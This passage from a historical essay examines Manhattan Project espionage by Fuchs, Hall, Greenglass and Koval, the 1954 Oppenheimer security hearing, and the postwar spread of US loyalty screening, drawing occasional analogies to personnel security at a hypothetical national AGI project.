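The Soviet Union did much better. It first learned of British and American interest in a bomb in September 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed, probably from a British official's private secretary. The scientists' secrecy was another clue. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing in Britain and America and wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942.

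At least four Soviet spies then passed the project's screening and went undetected during the war.

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain and offered to spy for Soviet intelligence in 1941. He reached Los Alamos with a team of British scientists, whom the Americans accepted largely on Britain's assurance that it had vetted them. He worked on the theory of the bomb and gave the Soviets detailed information about its design. Years later, American codebreakers in the VENONA program found evidence pointing to him in Soviet intelligence cables. He confessed in January 1950.

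Theodore Hall came to Los Alamos from Harvard at 18, so investigators had little of his past to check. He contacted Soviet intelligence on his own initiative in November 1944. The FBI identified him in the early 1950s from Soviet cables decrypted by the VENONA project. The government did not prosecute him, because he admitted nothing and it didn't want to reveal in court that it could read the cables. The public learned about him only in the 1990s.

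David Greenglass should have been easier to catch. According to the Nuclear Museum, he and his wife joined the Young Communist League in early 1943, but the Army still assigned him to the project in July 1944 and sent him to Los Alamos as a machinist a month later. He passed information through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. The FBI found him in 1950 through a courier it had traced from Fuchs's confession.

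George Koval is the least known of the four. Ray Smith, the historian of the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, names him as one of two spies who worked there. Koval was born in Iowa, but his family moved to the Soviet Union in 1932. He studied chemistry in Moscow, and Soviet military intelligence sent him back to America in 1940. The US Army drafted him, trained him and assigned him to Oak Ridge. His job, checking for radiation, let him move around the site. He left the United States in 1948. Most Americans first heard of him in 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award.

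Neither the background checks nor the surveillance of staff exposed any of these men, and the project's security officers didn't know what they had missed. Aftergood quotes the official History's claim that prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information." A security service's own view of its success is weak evidence, because it can't count the spies it overlooks.

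OSTI estimates that spying sped up the first Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. The physicist Leo Szilard claimed that compartmentalization had delayed the American project by 18 months, because people in different compartments each knew half of an important fact about uranium. If both are right, compartmentalization delayed the United States about as much as spying helped the Soviet Union. Szilard disliked the Army's restrictions and could not test his estimate, so he may well have exaggerated. But James Franck, a physicist who accepted that the Army had to be strict, also thought the policy had wasted talent and "precious time."

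### Too weak, or aimed at the wrong people?

One explanation for the failure is that the screening was too weak, which fits three of the four spies quite well. A search for communists should have found Greenglass's membership in the league. A modern top secret investigation would have had a good chance of exposing Koval's years in Moscow. RAND's level 5 would have excluded Fuchs because he wasn't American, but it would also have excluded the other British scientists. Stronger screening might still have missed Hall.

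The other explanation is that the system watched the wrong people. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *A Secrecy Sieve* says it caught 1,500 "small fry" while the big fish got away, and the article that Batvinis reposts similarly describes a blind spot toward the Soviet Union. This criticism is only partly fair, because Army agents were already investigating Soviet spying in early 1943. They were also broadly right to suspect communists, since Fuchs, Greenglass and Hall all were.

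The agents paid too much attention to politically visible people. Lomanitz organized a union and was open about his views, which a spy would be unlikely to do. Fuchs worked quietly and attracted no attention. Screening for open political activity tends to find activists, and a spy can evade it by staying out of politics.

Investigators got better results by tracking Soviet agents and communications. The FBI uncovered a leak at the Chicago laboratory in 1944 after it learned that a Soviet agent was meeting employees there, and VENONA worked by reading Soviet messages. At Berkeley, too, investigators followed contacts between the Soviet consulate, the Communist Party and the laboratory. This still meant spying on some Americans, but it gave investigators a reason to suspect a particular person before investigating them, which raised the base rate in the earlier calculation.

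OSTI is more pessimistic and considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept Soviet spies out. Most of the spies volunteered, and they acted out of belief rather than for money. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about each other, so catching one wouldn't necessarily have led to the others.

The best historical argument for loyalty screening is that a question about communism might have caught at least one of these men, while a check of bank records would have missed them all. But the same question would also have excluded many people who never spied. OSTI writes that many physicists had belonged to the Communist Party before the war, and that hundreds of Americans gave the Soviets secrets, while the party had thousands of members. Even if every spy had belonged to the party, most members weren't spies.

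### When Groves needed someone

The project was short of trained scientists, so Groves didn't apply a strict political test. Its leaders weighed the risk of employing a suspect against what that person could contribute. Groves later wrote that every security decision was based on the need to finish the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in July 1943, despite a security file full of communist friends and relatives, because he considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project." Four years later, Groves acknowledged that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him. Groves was probably right to clear him. Los Alamos built the bomb in a little over two years under Oppenheimer, and other people did the damaging spying there.

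Lomanitz got no such exception, even though Oppenheimer and Lawrence both wanted to keep him. The project could manage without a 21-year-old graduate student. Urgency therefore loosened the screening for Oppenheimer, who knew almost everything about the bomb, but not for a student who knew much less. A government racing to build AGI would be under similar pressure to overlook the doubtful associations of its best researchers, but could still be strict with people who were easier to replace.

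## The Oppenheimer hearing: when advice became a security question

Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in 1943, but the Army and the FBI kept adding to their files on him. In 1954, after he had advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, the government used those files to revoke his clearance.

### What the file contained

The FBI opened its file on Oppenheimer in March 1941. According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online account that quotes many of the original documents, agents then watched him for more than a decade, often with illegal wiretaps. At Los Alamos, security staff tapped his phones and read his mail. Polenberg's abridged edition of the hearing transcript, also titled *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), quotes Lansdale, the project's wartime security chief: "We did all sorts of nasty things."

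The agents learned that Oppenheimer's wife, brother, sister-in-law and former fiancée had been communists, as had several of his best students. He had also given money through the Communist Party until at least 1942, largely to help the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War. None of this was a crime, and the Army's security officers knew about it while he ran Los Alamos.

The most damaging entry concerned Oppenheimer's friend Haakon Chevalier, the French teacher at Berkeley. In late 1942 or early 1943, a man named George Eltenton asked Chevalier to find out whether Oppenheimer would pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused. He waited until August 1943 to tell Colonel Boris Pash of Army intelligence, and he withheld Chevalier's name and claimed there had been three approaches instead of one. He named Chevalier in December, when Groves ordered him to. In 1946 he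 told the FBI that he had made up the story he told Pash.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over nuclear weapons work from the Army, reviewed Oppenheimer's record in 1947 and cleared him. He chaired its General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, until 1952. The government relied on his advice throughout, while knowing about his communist friends and his lie to Pash.

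### From adviser to suspect

In October 1949, a few weeks after the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test, the committee advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. It gave technical, strategic, political and moral reasons. Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, and the physicist Edward Teller lobbied for the bomb, and President Truman ordered work on it to continue in January 1950.

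Oppenheimer made more enemies over the next three years. He angered the Air Force by recommending smaller battlefield weapons and better air defenses, when it wanted to rely on large bombs and long-range bombers. He also wanted officials to tell the public more about the arms race. In a 1953 article he complained that officials who knew the facts could find nobody to discuss them with. Strauss also had a personal grievance, because Oppenheimer had humiliated him at a congressional hearing in 1949.

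Strauss became chairman of the AEC in mid-1953 and told President Eisenhower that he couldn't do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the program. That April, Eisenhower had signed Executive Order 10450, which required a federal worker's employment to be "clearly consistent" with national security, so loyalty alone was not enough.

In November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The FBI thought Borden had distorted many of the facts, though it still considered Oppenheimer a serious threat. An AEC security official called the letter "a rehash of old stuff." Eisenhower nevertheless cut Oppenheimer off from secret information on December 3. Polenberg thinks the administration was less worried about Oppenheimer than about the possibility that Senator Joseph McCarthy would attack it for doing nothing.

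Strauss and Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, showed Oppenheimer a draft list of charges on December 21. He could give up his consulting contract quietly or ask for a hearing, and he had less than a day to decide. He refused to resign because he thought it would mean accepting that he was unfit to serve.

Most of the charges in Nichols's formal letter of December 23 concerned the years from 1938 to 1943. In the last one, Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had strongly opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had "definitely slowed down its development." Nichols listed Oppenheimer's moral objections, his doubts about whether the bomb would work and his view that it was politically undesirable, all matters on which the government had asked for his advice.

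### How the AEC ran the hearing

The hearing lasted from April 12 to May 6, 1954. On paper, Oppenheimer had ample means to defend himself. His four lawyers could question every witness, and 32 of the 40 witnesses appeared on his behalf. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) concluded that "he had a just hearing."

Strauss worked behind the scenes to get the result he wanted. He chose the board's three members largely because he expected them to vote against Oppenheimer: Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the Army; Thomas Morgan, a retired industrialist; and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor. Evans voted in Oppenheimer's favor. Strauss also hired Roger Robb, an aggressive trial lawyer, who spent a week before the hearing going through the files with the board, without the defense present.

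Besides 3,000 pages of testimony, the board read about 3,000 pages of files, much of which Oppenheimer's side never saw. The AEC refused requests for documents, saying they were secret, then sometimes declassified the same documents during cross-examination so that Robb could surprise a witness with them. Lloyd Garrison, Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, was partly responsible for his own difficulties, because he first decided not to seek a clearance and didn't ask for one until March 26. Nichols replied that there wasn't time to investigate him before the hearing, although Robb had got his clearance in eight days.

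The FBI also spied on the defense. Its agents had bugged the office where Oppenheimer discussed the charges with two lawyers on December 21, and later tapped his phones and listened to his legal team. A historian quoted in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* counts at least 273 wiretap reports that an FBI official carried to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954. Strauss later thanked the bureau because the AEC had been "aware beforehand of the moves he was contemplating."

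Agents had started watching Oppenheimer to find out whether he was helping the Soviet Union, but by 1954 they were helping one side win a hearing. Robb also used what wartime agents had learned about a night Oppenheimer spent with his former fiancée, Jean Tatlock. An official who wants to use surveillance information for a different purpose can do so without any new surveillance power.

### Loyal, but a security risk

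On May 27 the board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. It unanimously found him loyal and wrote that he seemed to have an "unusual ability to keep to himself vital secrets." Gray and Morgan gave four reasons for refusing him: he had disregarded the rules of the security system, he was susceptible to influence, his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing, and he had been less than candid with the board. They added that "any doubts whatsoever" had to count in favor of national security (quoted in Time's *The Atom*).

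A loyal person can still be a security risk, as with the engineer whose parents live in Shanghai. The law also required the AEC to judge "character, associations, and loyalty," so loyalty alone was not enough. But character and associations usually matter because they bear on whether a person will keep secrets, and the board had also found that Oppenheimer was good at keeping them.

Gray and Morgan, the board's majority, faulted Oppenheimer for a lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb, because the work would have gone faster with his support. The board found that he had not openly opposed the project after Truman's decision or refused to cooperate. But whatever his motives, the majority wrote, "the security interests of the United States were affected." On this reasoning, anyone whose advice slows a weapon down can be a security risk, even if they never reveal a secret. Evans dissented,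 writing that there was "absolutely nothing" in the testimony to show that Oppenheimer had hindered the bomb.

Teller reasoned similarly when he testified that he would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more." He had disagreed with Oppenheimer about the hydrogen bomb for years, and it is hard to tell how much of his distrust had any other source.

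After scientists protested, Nichols dropped the objection to Oppenheimer's opinions. His recommendation of June 12, which he never showed to the defense, cited the hydrogen bomb issue only as evidence that Oppenheimer had been untruthful. On June 29 the commissioners voted four to one against Oppenheimer, just before his clearance was due to expire anyway. The majority found "fundamental defects" in his character. It also stated that neither the commission nor the board had attached importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate, which is hard to reconcile with the board's report.

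Thomas Murray, who voted with the majority, gave different reasons. Murray (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, rejected opposition to the bomb as a ground for the decision and warned against creating a "crime of opinion." But he defined loyalty, for anyone working in the atomic program, as obedience to its security rules. Oppenheimer had kept up friendships those rules discouraged, so Murray called him disloyal, "however innocent" the friendships were. This standard protects employees' opinions but gives their friendships very little protection.

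Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, dissented. He thought the only question was whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets, intentionally or not. The government had watched Oppenheimer for much of eleven years and had no indication that he ever had. Smyth wrote in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1954) that the security system "is nothing to worship," since it exists to protect secrets. If so, a decade of surveillance that finds no leak should count heavily in a person's favor, but the majority treated the record of those years mainly as a source of contradictions.

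### Why the old file mattered again

Officials had known most of the damaging information since 1943 and had twice decided that it didn't disqualify Oppenheimer. By 1954 the standard was stricter, and Groves himself testified, "I would not clear Dr. Oppenheimer today." But the stricter standard doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the AEC had cleared him in 1947 under the same law, which already required it to consider character and associations. The people applying the law, the political climate, and Oppenheimer's place in the argument over the bomb had also changed.

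Oppenheimer seems to have been in serious danger only because he had both an unpopular opinion and a thick security file. Seven other members of the advisory committee also opposed the crash program, and none of them lost a clearance over it, so opposition alone was not enough. The physicist John Wheeler, who worked on the hydrogen bomb, lost top-secret material about it while traveling between Washington and Princeton, and the AEC reprimanded him but let him go on working. The comparison isn't exact, because Wheeler was careless and didn't lie to anyone, but he had actually lost a secret.

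The file also helped produce new offenses, because almost anyone would contradict themselves somewhere if a lawyer could compare their memory with a decade of recorded conversations. The commission's majority gave six examples of dishonesty, and four of them depended on what Oppenheimer had told security officers in 1943. In one, he testified that he would not have written a letter supporting his former student Rossi Lomanitz if he had known that Lomanitz was an active communist. Records showed that he had known. But he had sent the letter to Lansdale, whom he had told about Lomanitz's party membership, so he can hardly have been trying to deceive Lansdale. Smyth thought the mistaken testimony was an error of memory after eleven years.

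A researcher at a national AGI project could find herself in the same position. Suppose she advises against training a more powerful model because she thinks it would be unsafe. The security office already has her travel reports, her foreign contacts and perhaps years of saved chats, all collected for good reasons. A new director who sees her advice as an obstacle could order a fresh review of her file instead of punishing her for the advice. Most directors probably wouldn't, and few advisers have an enemy as determined as Strauss, but her protection would depend largely on the director's restraint.

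### Whether his lies justified the decision

One can make a good case for the commission's decision without considering the hydrogen bomb. During the war, Oppenheimer lied to a counterintelligence officer about a real attempt at Soviet espionage. He waited about eight months to report it, then held back Chevalier's name for nearly four more, and he admitted under oath that this had impeded the investigation. Even Smyth called his conduct inexcusable. The Army had removed Lomanitz, a student, from secret work without any hearing, so it seems unfair to treat the director of the laboratory more leniently.

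Oppenheimer also stayed friends with Chevalier and visited him in Paris in December 1953. Nobody had yet told Oppenheimer about the suspension, so he had every reason to think he was still cleared for some of the country's most important secrets. He could say only that he had a "strong guess" that Chevalier was no longer active in the party. An ordinary security officer could reasonably have worried about this, although nothing indicates that the two men discussed anything secret.

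Nichols argued that the story Oppenheimer told in 1943 was true and the later one false. He asked why anyone would protect a friend by inventing a story that made the friend look more guilty. Oppenheimer had no good answer. "I wish I could explain to you better why I falsified and fabricated," he told the board. The majority of the commission didn't decide which version was true, because Oppenheimer had lied to the government either in 1943 or later.

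The lie would have been a fair reason to remove him in 1943 and perhaps to refuse him in 1947. By 1954, after eleven years without a similar incident, it was much weaker evidence of what he would do next. It also doesn't explain why the government acted when it did, because he had told the FBI in 1946 that the story was false. The commission replied that no board had ever examined the old allegations under oath. That is a reasonable argument for holding a hearing, but a weaker argument for holding one in which the prosecution listened to the defense's private conversations.

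Historians still disagree about whether Oppenheimer belonged to the Communist Party, which he always denied. The board called him an active fellow traveler but found no evidence of membership in the strict sense. Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb* (2002) argues that he belonged to a secret party unit at Berkeley. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's *American Prometheus* (2005) accepts that he was close to the party but rejects the claim that he joined. *Spies* (2009), by John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, uses notes from Soviet intelligence archives to argue that he had been a member but was not a spy.

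If Oppenheimer was a member of the Communist Party, he lied about it for years, which would be a more serious deception than the one over Chevalier. It would strengthen the case that he shouldn't have had a clearance under the 1954 rules. It would also count against loyalty screening, because a strict political test would have excluded the man who built Los Alamos without preventing any leak from him.

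### What the 2022 order changed

The AEC published the hearing transcript in 1954 with classified passages removed. The Department of Energy restored them in 2014 in *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2015) cites scholars' view, reported in the New York Times, that the restored passages contain no damning evidence against Oppenheimer and tend to exonerate him.

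On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision, canceling its legal effect. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she called the original process flawed and said it had violated the AEC's own regulations. In the order, she also found that the violations were "material to the fairness of the proceeding."

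The order deliberately didn't address the merits of the case, so it leaves open whether a fair board could have refused Oppenheimer a clearance because of his lies or his friends. It also doesn't settle the question of party membership. But process and merits are hard to separate fully here, because several of the alleged falsehoods came out when Robb confronted Oppenheimer with documents he hadn't been able to review. If he had read them first, he might have contradicted himself less.

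The order corrected the record 68 years late, but it couldn't return Oppenheimer to government work because he had died in 1967. An employee who loses access for bad reasons needs an independent review while the project can still use her advice.

### Whether scientists became more guarded

Scientists immediately predicted that the case would damage the advice the government received. On June 12, 1954, the council of the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, protested against the board's reasoning in a statement that the American Institute of Physics printed the next month. The council warned that an adviser who feared a later challenge might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid." Garrison also asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a board might someday weigh his enthusiasm for an official program.

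The board had expected this reaction. It wrote that it would deplore any notion that scientists were under attack, and that a reasonable inquiry into one man was not an attack on all of them. But an adviser who accepted this could still worry, knowing that the board had counted Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm against him.

The physicist Isidor Rabi pointed out a milder remedy at the hearing: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him." The AEC could have let the contract run out and asked others for advice. A commissioner quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* thought it was impractical to postpone the decision, because laboratories were still sending Oppenheimer secret reports and scientists needed to know whether they could consult him. The AEC could probably have settled this by quietly telling the laboratories to stop sending the reports.

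Some evidence suggests that scientists kept speaking out. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the physicist Fred Ribe collected nearly 500 signatures from its staff soon after Oppenheimer lost his clearance. The signers depended on clearances themselves. In 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Eisenhower set up a science advisory committee in the White House. Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had both testified for Oppenheimer, served on it. Bethe was soon making the technical case for a ban on nuclear tests, another position unpopular with the bomb's supporters.

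Rabi and Bethe were famous, however, so their willingness to speak is weak evidence of how freely a junior physicist with a communist cousin would have spoken. Someone who softened a report or declined a government post out of fear would have had good reason not to write that down. Nextgov's *DOE Declassifies Oppenheimer Security Clearance Hearing Transcripts* (2014) quotes Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, who sees the case as a breakdown in relations between scientists and the government. His view supports the idea that trust suffered, but it doesn't measure how much advice changed.

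The witnesses had a more specific reason to be careful next time. Gray promised more than thirty times that the AEC would not take the initiative in publishing their testimony. On June 15, 1954, the government released the 992-page transcript, without the classified passages, and did not ask the witnesses' permission. A former AEC lawyer later wrote that Strauss wanted it published because a bug had picked up Oppenheimer's attorneys saying that publication would hurt their client.

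## How screening spread from atomic work to millions of workers

By the time Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, the federal government was also screening food inspectors, librarians and longshoremen, most of whom had no access to secrets. If atomic security caused this expansion, it is the best historical evidence that screening for an AGI project would spread too. Congress wrote background checks into atomic law in August 1946, and President Truman ordered them for the whole civil service less than eight months later, so the timing seems to fit. But the government had been checking its employees for subversion since before the Manhattan Project, and politicians had reasons to expand the checks that were unrelated to the bomb.

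### The programs

When Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it kept the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* explains. Nobody could see atomic secrets until the FBI had reported on their character, associations and loyalty and the AEC had decided that giving them access was safe. The AEC's own employees also needed an FBI investigation.

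This program soon reached beyond the laboratories. According to the National Archives' *Classification 116*, in 1947 the FBI agreed to investigate the staff of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC and, when the AEC asked, whole companies and their top officers. By 1951 the bureau had so many cases that it lobbied to change the law, and the next year Congress moved many of them to the Civil Service Commission, which managed federal hiring.

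Executive Order 9835, which Truman signed in March 1947, covered every civilian employee of the executive branch and every applicant for those jobs. In the preamble, reproduced in Truman Library's *Executive Order 9835*, he wrote that the loyalty of the "overwhelming majority" was beyond question, but that any disloyal employee was a threat to democracy. By that reasoning, even if disloyalty was rare, that was no reason to stop screening everyone.

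*The Federal Loyalty Program* (Rackow, 1961) describes how the program worked. Officials first checked each person's record and asked for a full investigation if they found something suspicious. About 150 loyalty boards judged the cases. An accused employee received written charges, could bring a lawyer and witnesses to a hearing, and could appeal to a central Loyalty Review Board, but usually couldn't find out who had accused them. A board could dismiss someone if there were "reasonable grounds" to believe they were disloyal.

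Besides spying and treason, the boards considered whether an employee belonged to or sympathized with any group on the attorney general's list of subversive organizations. The attorney general added groups without giving them notice or a hearing. *McCarthyism and the Second Red Scare* (Storrs, 2015) points out that the list eventually had about 280 organizations, very few of which did anything illegal. One common reason for suspicion was membership in a left-leaning Washington bookshop that gave its members discounts.

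In April 1951, *Executive Order 10241* (Truman, 1951) lowered the standard to "reasonable doubt" about a person's loyalty. According to Storrs, the boards had cleared more than 9,300 employees after full investigations under the first standard, and the change reopened the cases of at least 2,756 of them.

The AEC also began asking about the politics of people who had no access to atomic secrets. It funded fellowships for several hundred young scientists, many in unclassified fields. In May 1949 a radio commentator reported that one fellow, a North Carolina physics student named Hans Freistadt, was openly a communist. The AEC then required all fellows to take a loyalty oath and sign a statement that they were not communists. Congress demanded an FBI investigation of every fellow, even those who would never have access to secrets. The scientific body that selected the fellows protested, and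 the AEC cut the program back sharply.

Other programs covered private industry. The Defense Department screened contractors' employees who needed classified information, and after the Korean War began in 1950 the Coast Guard started screening seamen and dockworkers.

In April 1953, President Eisenhower replaced Truman's program with *Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953), whose preamble required federal employees to be "reliable, trustworthy, of good conduct and character" as well as loyal. The new grounds for dismissal included heavy drinking, drug addiction, mental disorder, "sexual perversion" and anything that might expose a person to pressure. Eisenhower also abolished the Loyalty Review Board and extended to every agency a 1950 law that let the heads of eleven sensitive agencies suspend employees immediately.

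Each agency head could now decide what counted as a security risk. The Harvard Crimson's *The Eisenhower Administration* (1956) gives the example of Wolf Ladejinsky, whom the State Department cleared and the Agriculture Department then suspended. The Air Force removed a reserve officer, Milo Radulovich, because his sister was a communist. The government reversed both decisions only after public protest.

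Rackow quotes a 1956 report by New York City's bar association on how many people each federal program covered:

| Program | People covered | Question the government asked |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission and its contractors | About 80,000 | Would access to atomic secrets endanger the country, given the person's character, associations and loyalty? |
| Federal civilian employees | 2.3 million | Is employment "clearly consistent" with national security? |
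| Defense contractors' employees with access to secrets | Nearly 3 million | Is access clearly consistent with national security? |
| Seamen and dockworkers | About 800,000 | Would the person's presence on ships or docks harm national security? |
| Americans working for international organizations | More than 3,000 | Is there reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty? |

The AEC's program therefore covered only about 1.3 percent of these 6.2 million people. *The Operation of Personnel Security Programs* (Brown, 1955) reports that the armed forces had their own program and about a million more people than the civilian workforce.

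Ralph Brown, a law professor, estimated in 1958 that about 20 percent of the American labor force faced some kind of loyalty test. That would be roughly 13 or 14 million people. The federal programs and the armed forces account for most of them, and the rest presumably worked mainly for states, cities, schools and private employers. The estimate doesn't measure how harsh the tests were, because it counts people who only had to sign an oath along with people whose neighbors were questioned by an investigator.

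### Who lost their jobs

More than five million federal workers went through loyalty screening between 1947 and 1956. Storrs estimates that 2,700 were dismissed (about one in 1,850) and 12,000 resigned. The Week's *Removing ‘the enemy within’* reports that the program led to 25,000 in-depth investigations. These figures don't count contractors, dockworkers or rejected applicants, or measure the strain on people who kept their jobs after months of waiting, sometimes without pay.

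Eisenhower's officials reported much larger numbers. In October 1954 the Civil Service Commission announced that 6,926 people had left the government as security risks in just over a year, and that 1,743 of them were subversives. Reporters and Democrats in Congress had been demanding details, because leading Republicans were talking as if every security risk were a communist.

Rackow concludes that officials deliberately padded the totals of security risks. Of the first 2,727 people counted, only 429 had "subversive information" in their files, and the head of the commission couldn't say whether any of them were communists. Many had resigned, perhaps without knowing about the information, and others had lost their jobs under ordinary personnel rules. The State Department told Congress that it had dismissed 590 security risks, 11 of them subversive, while the commission、s figures for the department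 were 117 security risks, 43 of them subversive. The Air Force's chief security officer said he would bet that up to 95 percent of his service's cases were really about "unsuitability."

*Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*, from Today in Civil Liberties History, gives a later government count of 8,008 people removed as security risks. By that count, 5,912 of the cases, or about three-quarters, had nothing to do with loyalty.

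Gay employees were among the main targets. Officials argued that foreign spies could blackmail them. A Senate committee looked for examples in 1950 and relied mainly on the case of an Austrian intelligence officer from before the First World War. The State Department and other agencies purged gay staff anyway. The Civil Service Commission's figures for the last seven months of 1953 include 207 people under "sex perversion," and historians' estimates for the whole period run into the thousands. The policy itself also made gay employees easier to blackmail, because they would lose their jobs if exposed. The commission dropped its general ban on gay employees in 1975, but the rules on clearances didn't forbid discrimination based on sexual orientation until 1995.

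The program uncovered very few spies. The Week's claim that it uncovered none is slightly too strong, because U.S. News & World Report's *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ* credits Eisenhower's recheck of federal workers with exposing Joseph Petersen, an NSA analyst. He pleaded guilty to misusing classified information and was sentenced to seven years in prison. Petersen had given secrets to the Dutch, who were allies, so a question about communism wouldn't have revealed him.

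Supporters of the program were right that Soviet spying was a serious problem. Storrs writes that more than 300 American communists passed information to the Soviet Union, some of them from government jobs. But they did so mainly during the Second World War, before Truman signed his order, and by 1947 defectors had already exposed much of the wartime network. Screening may still have kept some spies from applying, which a count of dismissals would not show.

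### What the FBI did with the files

The loyalty program made the FBI much larger, from 3,559 agents in 1946 to 7,029 in 1952. The bureau compared employees' names with its own records and with those of the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated suspected communists. Loyalty records were supposed to be confidential, but the bureau's director, J. Edgar Hoover, routinely gave material from them to congressional committees. Someone the government had cleared could therefore still face the same accusations at a public hearing.

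From 1951 to 1955 the FBI also secretly sent unsigned memos about teachers, lawyers and others it considered communists. Many of the people named lost their jobs without a hearing and couldn't challenge the evidence because they didn't know where it came from.

Storrs writes that the FBI kept track of former loyalty defendants even after the courts had curbed the screening. In 1956 the FBI began COINTELPRO, a secret program to disrupt the Communist Party, and later used it against civil rights and antiwar groups. Ten years of loyalty investigations had given Hoover more agents and informants and much more information, though COINTELPRO wasn't part of employee screening and he would probably have pursued these groups anyway.

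### Whether atomic security caused the spread

The legal basis for Truman's program was older than the atomic project. In 1938 Representative Martin Dies, a Texas Democrat, began using the House committee he led to accuse federal employees of communism. The following year Congress passed the Hatch Act, which was mostly about corruption and campaigning by federal workers. One section banned the government from employing anyone who belonged to an organization that advocated its overthrow. When Truman tightened his loyalty standard in 1951, he cited this section as part of his authority.

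Wartime officials had already built a small version of the program. Applicants for federal jobs filled out a long questionnaire, and in 1940 the Civil Service Commission told agencies they could remove members of communist, Nazi or fascist groups. In 1943 President Roosevelt set up a committee to advise agencies on such cases. These measures could not have been a reaction to atomic spying, because very few people in government knew the atomic project existed.

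But the wartime program hardly removed anyone. Dies gave the attorney general a list of 1,121 supposedly disloyal people, and Rackow reports that only two were dismissed. Between February 1944 and December 1946, Roosevelt's committee recorded 654 completed cases and 24 discharges. The Hatch Act can explain why the government had the power to screen its employees, but not why Truman decided to screen all of them.

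Two spy scandals helped change the politics of screening. In June 1945 the FBI arrested six people after finding hundreds of government documents at the offices of *Amerasia*, a magazine about Asia. The documents were mainly about China and the rest of Asia, not the atomic bomb, which the public hadn't yet heard of. The case mostly collapsed, partly because investigators had broken into the offices illegally, but it persuaded many conservatives that the government was protecting communists.

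One of the six was John Service, a diplomat. A grand jury refused to indict him, but the scandal threatened his career for over a decade, even though it had no connection to atomic secrets. The State Department cleared him in 1945, 1946, 1947 and 1949, but he lost his job in 1951 after the Loyalty Review Board applied the new "reasonable doubt" standard. The Supreme Court overturned his dismissal in 1957 because the department had broken its own rules.

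The second scandal did involve the bomb. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents about a spy ring in Canada. One of the people he exposed was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given the Soviets atomic information and samples of uranium. The news became public in February 1946, while Congress was writing the Atomic Energy Act, and strengthened the case for strict security rules in the law. The scandal also added to the general fear of communists in government.

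Party politics explains the timing of Truman's order better than either scandal. Republicans won control of Congress in November 1946 after campaigning partly on communism in government, and Truman appointed a commission on employee loyalty about two weeks later. The commission concluded that better techniques weren't enough and that people of "questioned loyalty" had to be kept out of the federal service, according to the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*. Storrs argues that Truman wanted to neutralize right-wing accusations but made them more believable. Truman probably would have issued some version of the order even if the United States had never built an atomic bomb.

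Atomic spying mattered more after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 and Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying in January 1950. Two weeks after the confession, Senator Joseph McCarthy drew national attention by claiming to have a list of communists in the State Department. But communists had also won the civil war in China, a jury had convicted the former diplomat Alger Hiss of lying about his contact with a Soviet spy, and the Korean War began that summer. Any of these events would have put pressure on Truman to tighten the rules, and it is impossible to say how much of the pressure came from the bomb.

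Officials may also have copied the atomic program, but the similarity between the AEC's standard and Eisenhower's is too weak to establish that they did. From 1946 the AEC judged people's character and associations as well as their loyalty, which the rest of the civil service didn't fully do until 1953. But Eisenhower took the wording of his standard from the 1950 law on sensitive agencies, which covered the AEC and ten others. Congress had already given some agencies similar powers of dismissal in 1940.

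The oath for AEC fellows, which was prompted by one communist physics student, is much better evidence. In 1950 Congress included a similar oath and anticommunist statement in the law that created the National Science Foundation, which gives grants in every field of basic science. In 1958 it applied the same requirement to college students who received federal loans under the National Defense Education Act. Some universities refused to take part, and Congress repealed the anticommunist statement in 1962.

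States and cities had their own traditions of loyalty testing. Storrs notes that 21 states already required loyalty oaths for teachers in 1936. She also cites the historian Michael Heale's finding that local campaigns were worst where established groups felt threatened. In Detroit, manufacturers were fighting unions, and in Atlanta, white supremacists were fighting the civil rights movement. If fear for atomic secrets had been the main cause, we would expect the campaigns to have been worst near the laboratories.

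### Why Britain screened fewer people

Britain had at least as much reason as the United States to worry about atomic spies. Nunn May and Fuchs worked for its atomic program during or after the war, and in 1950 Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist at Britain's main atomic research center, defected to the Soviet Union. If atomic spying naturally led to mass screening, Britain should have had it too.

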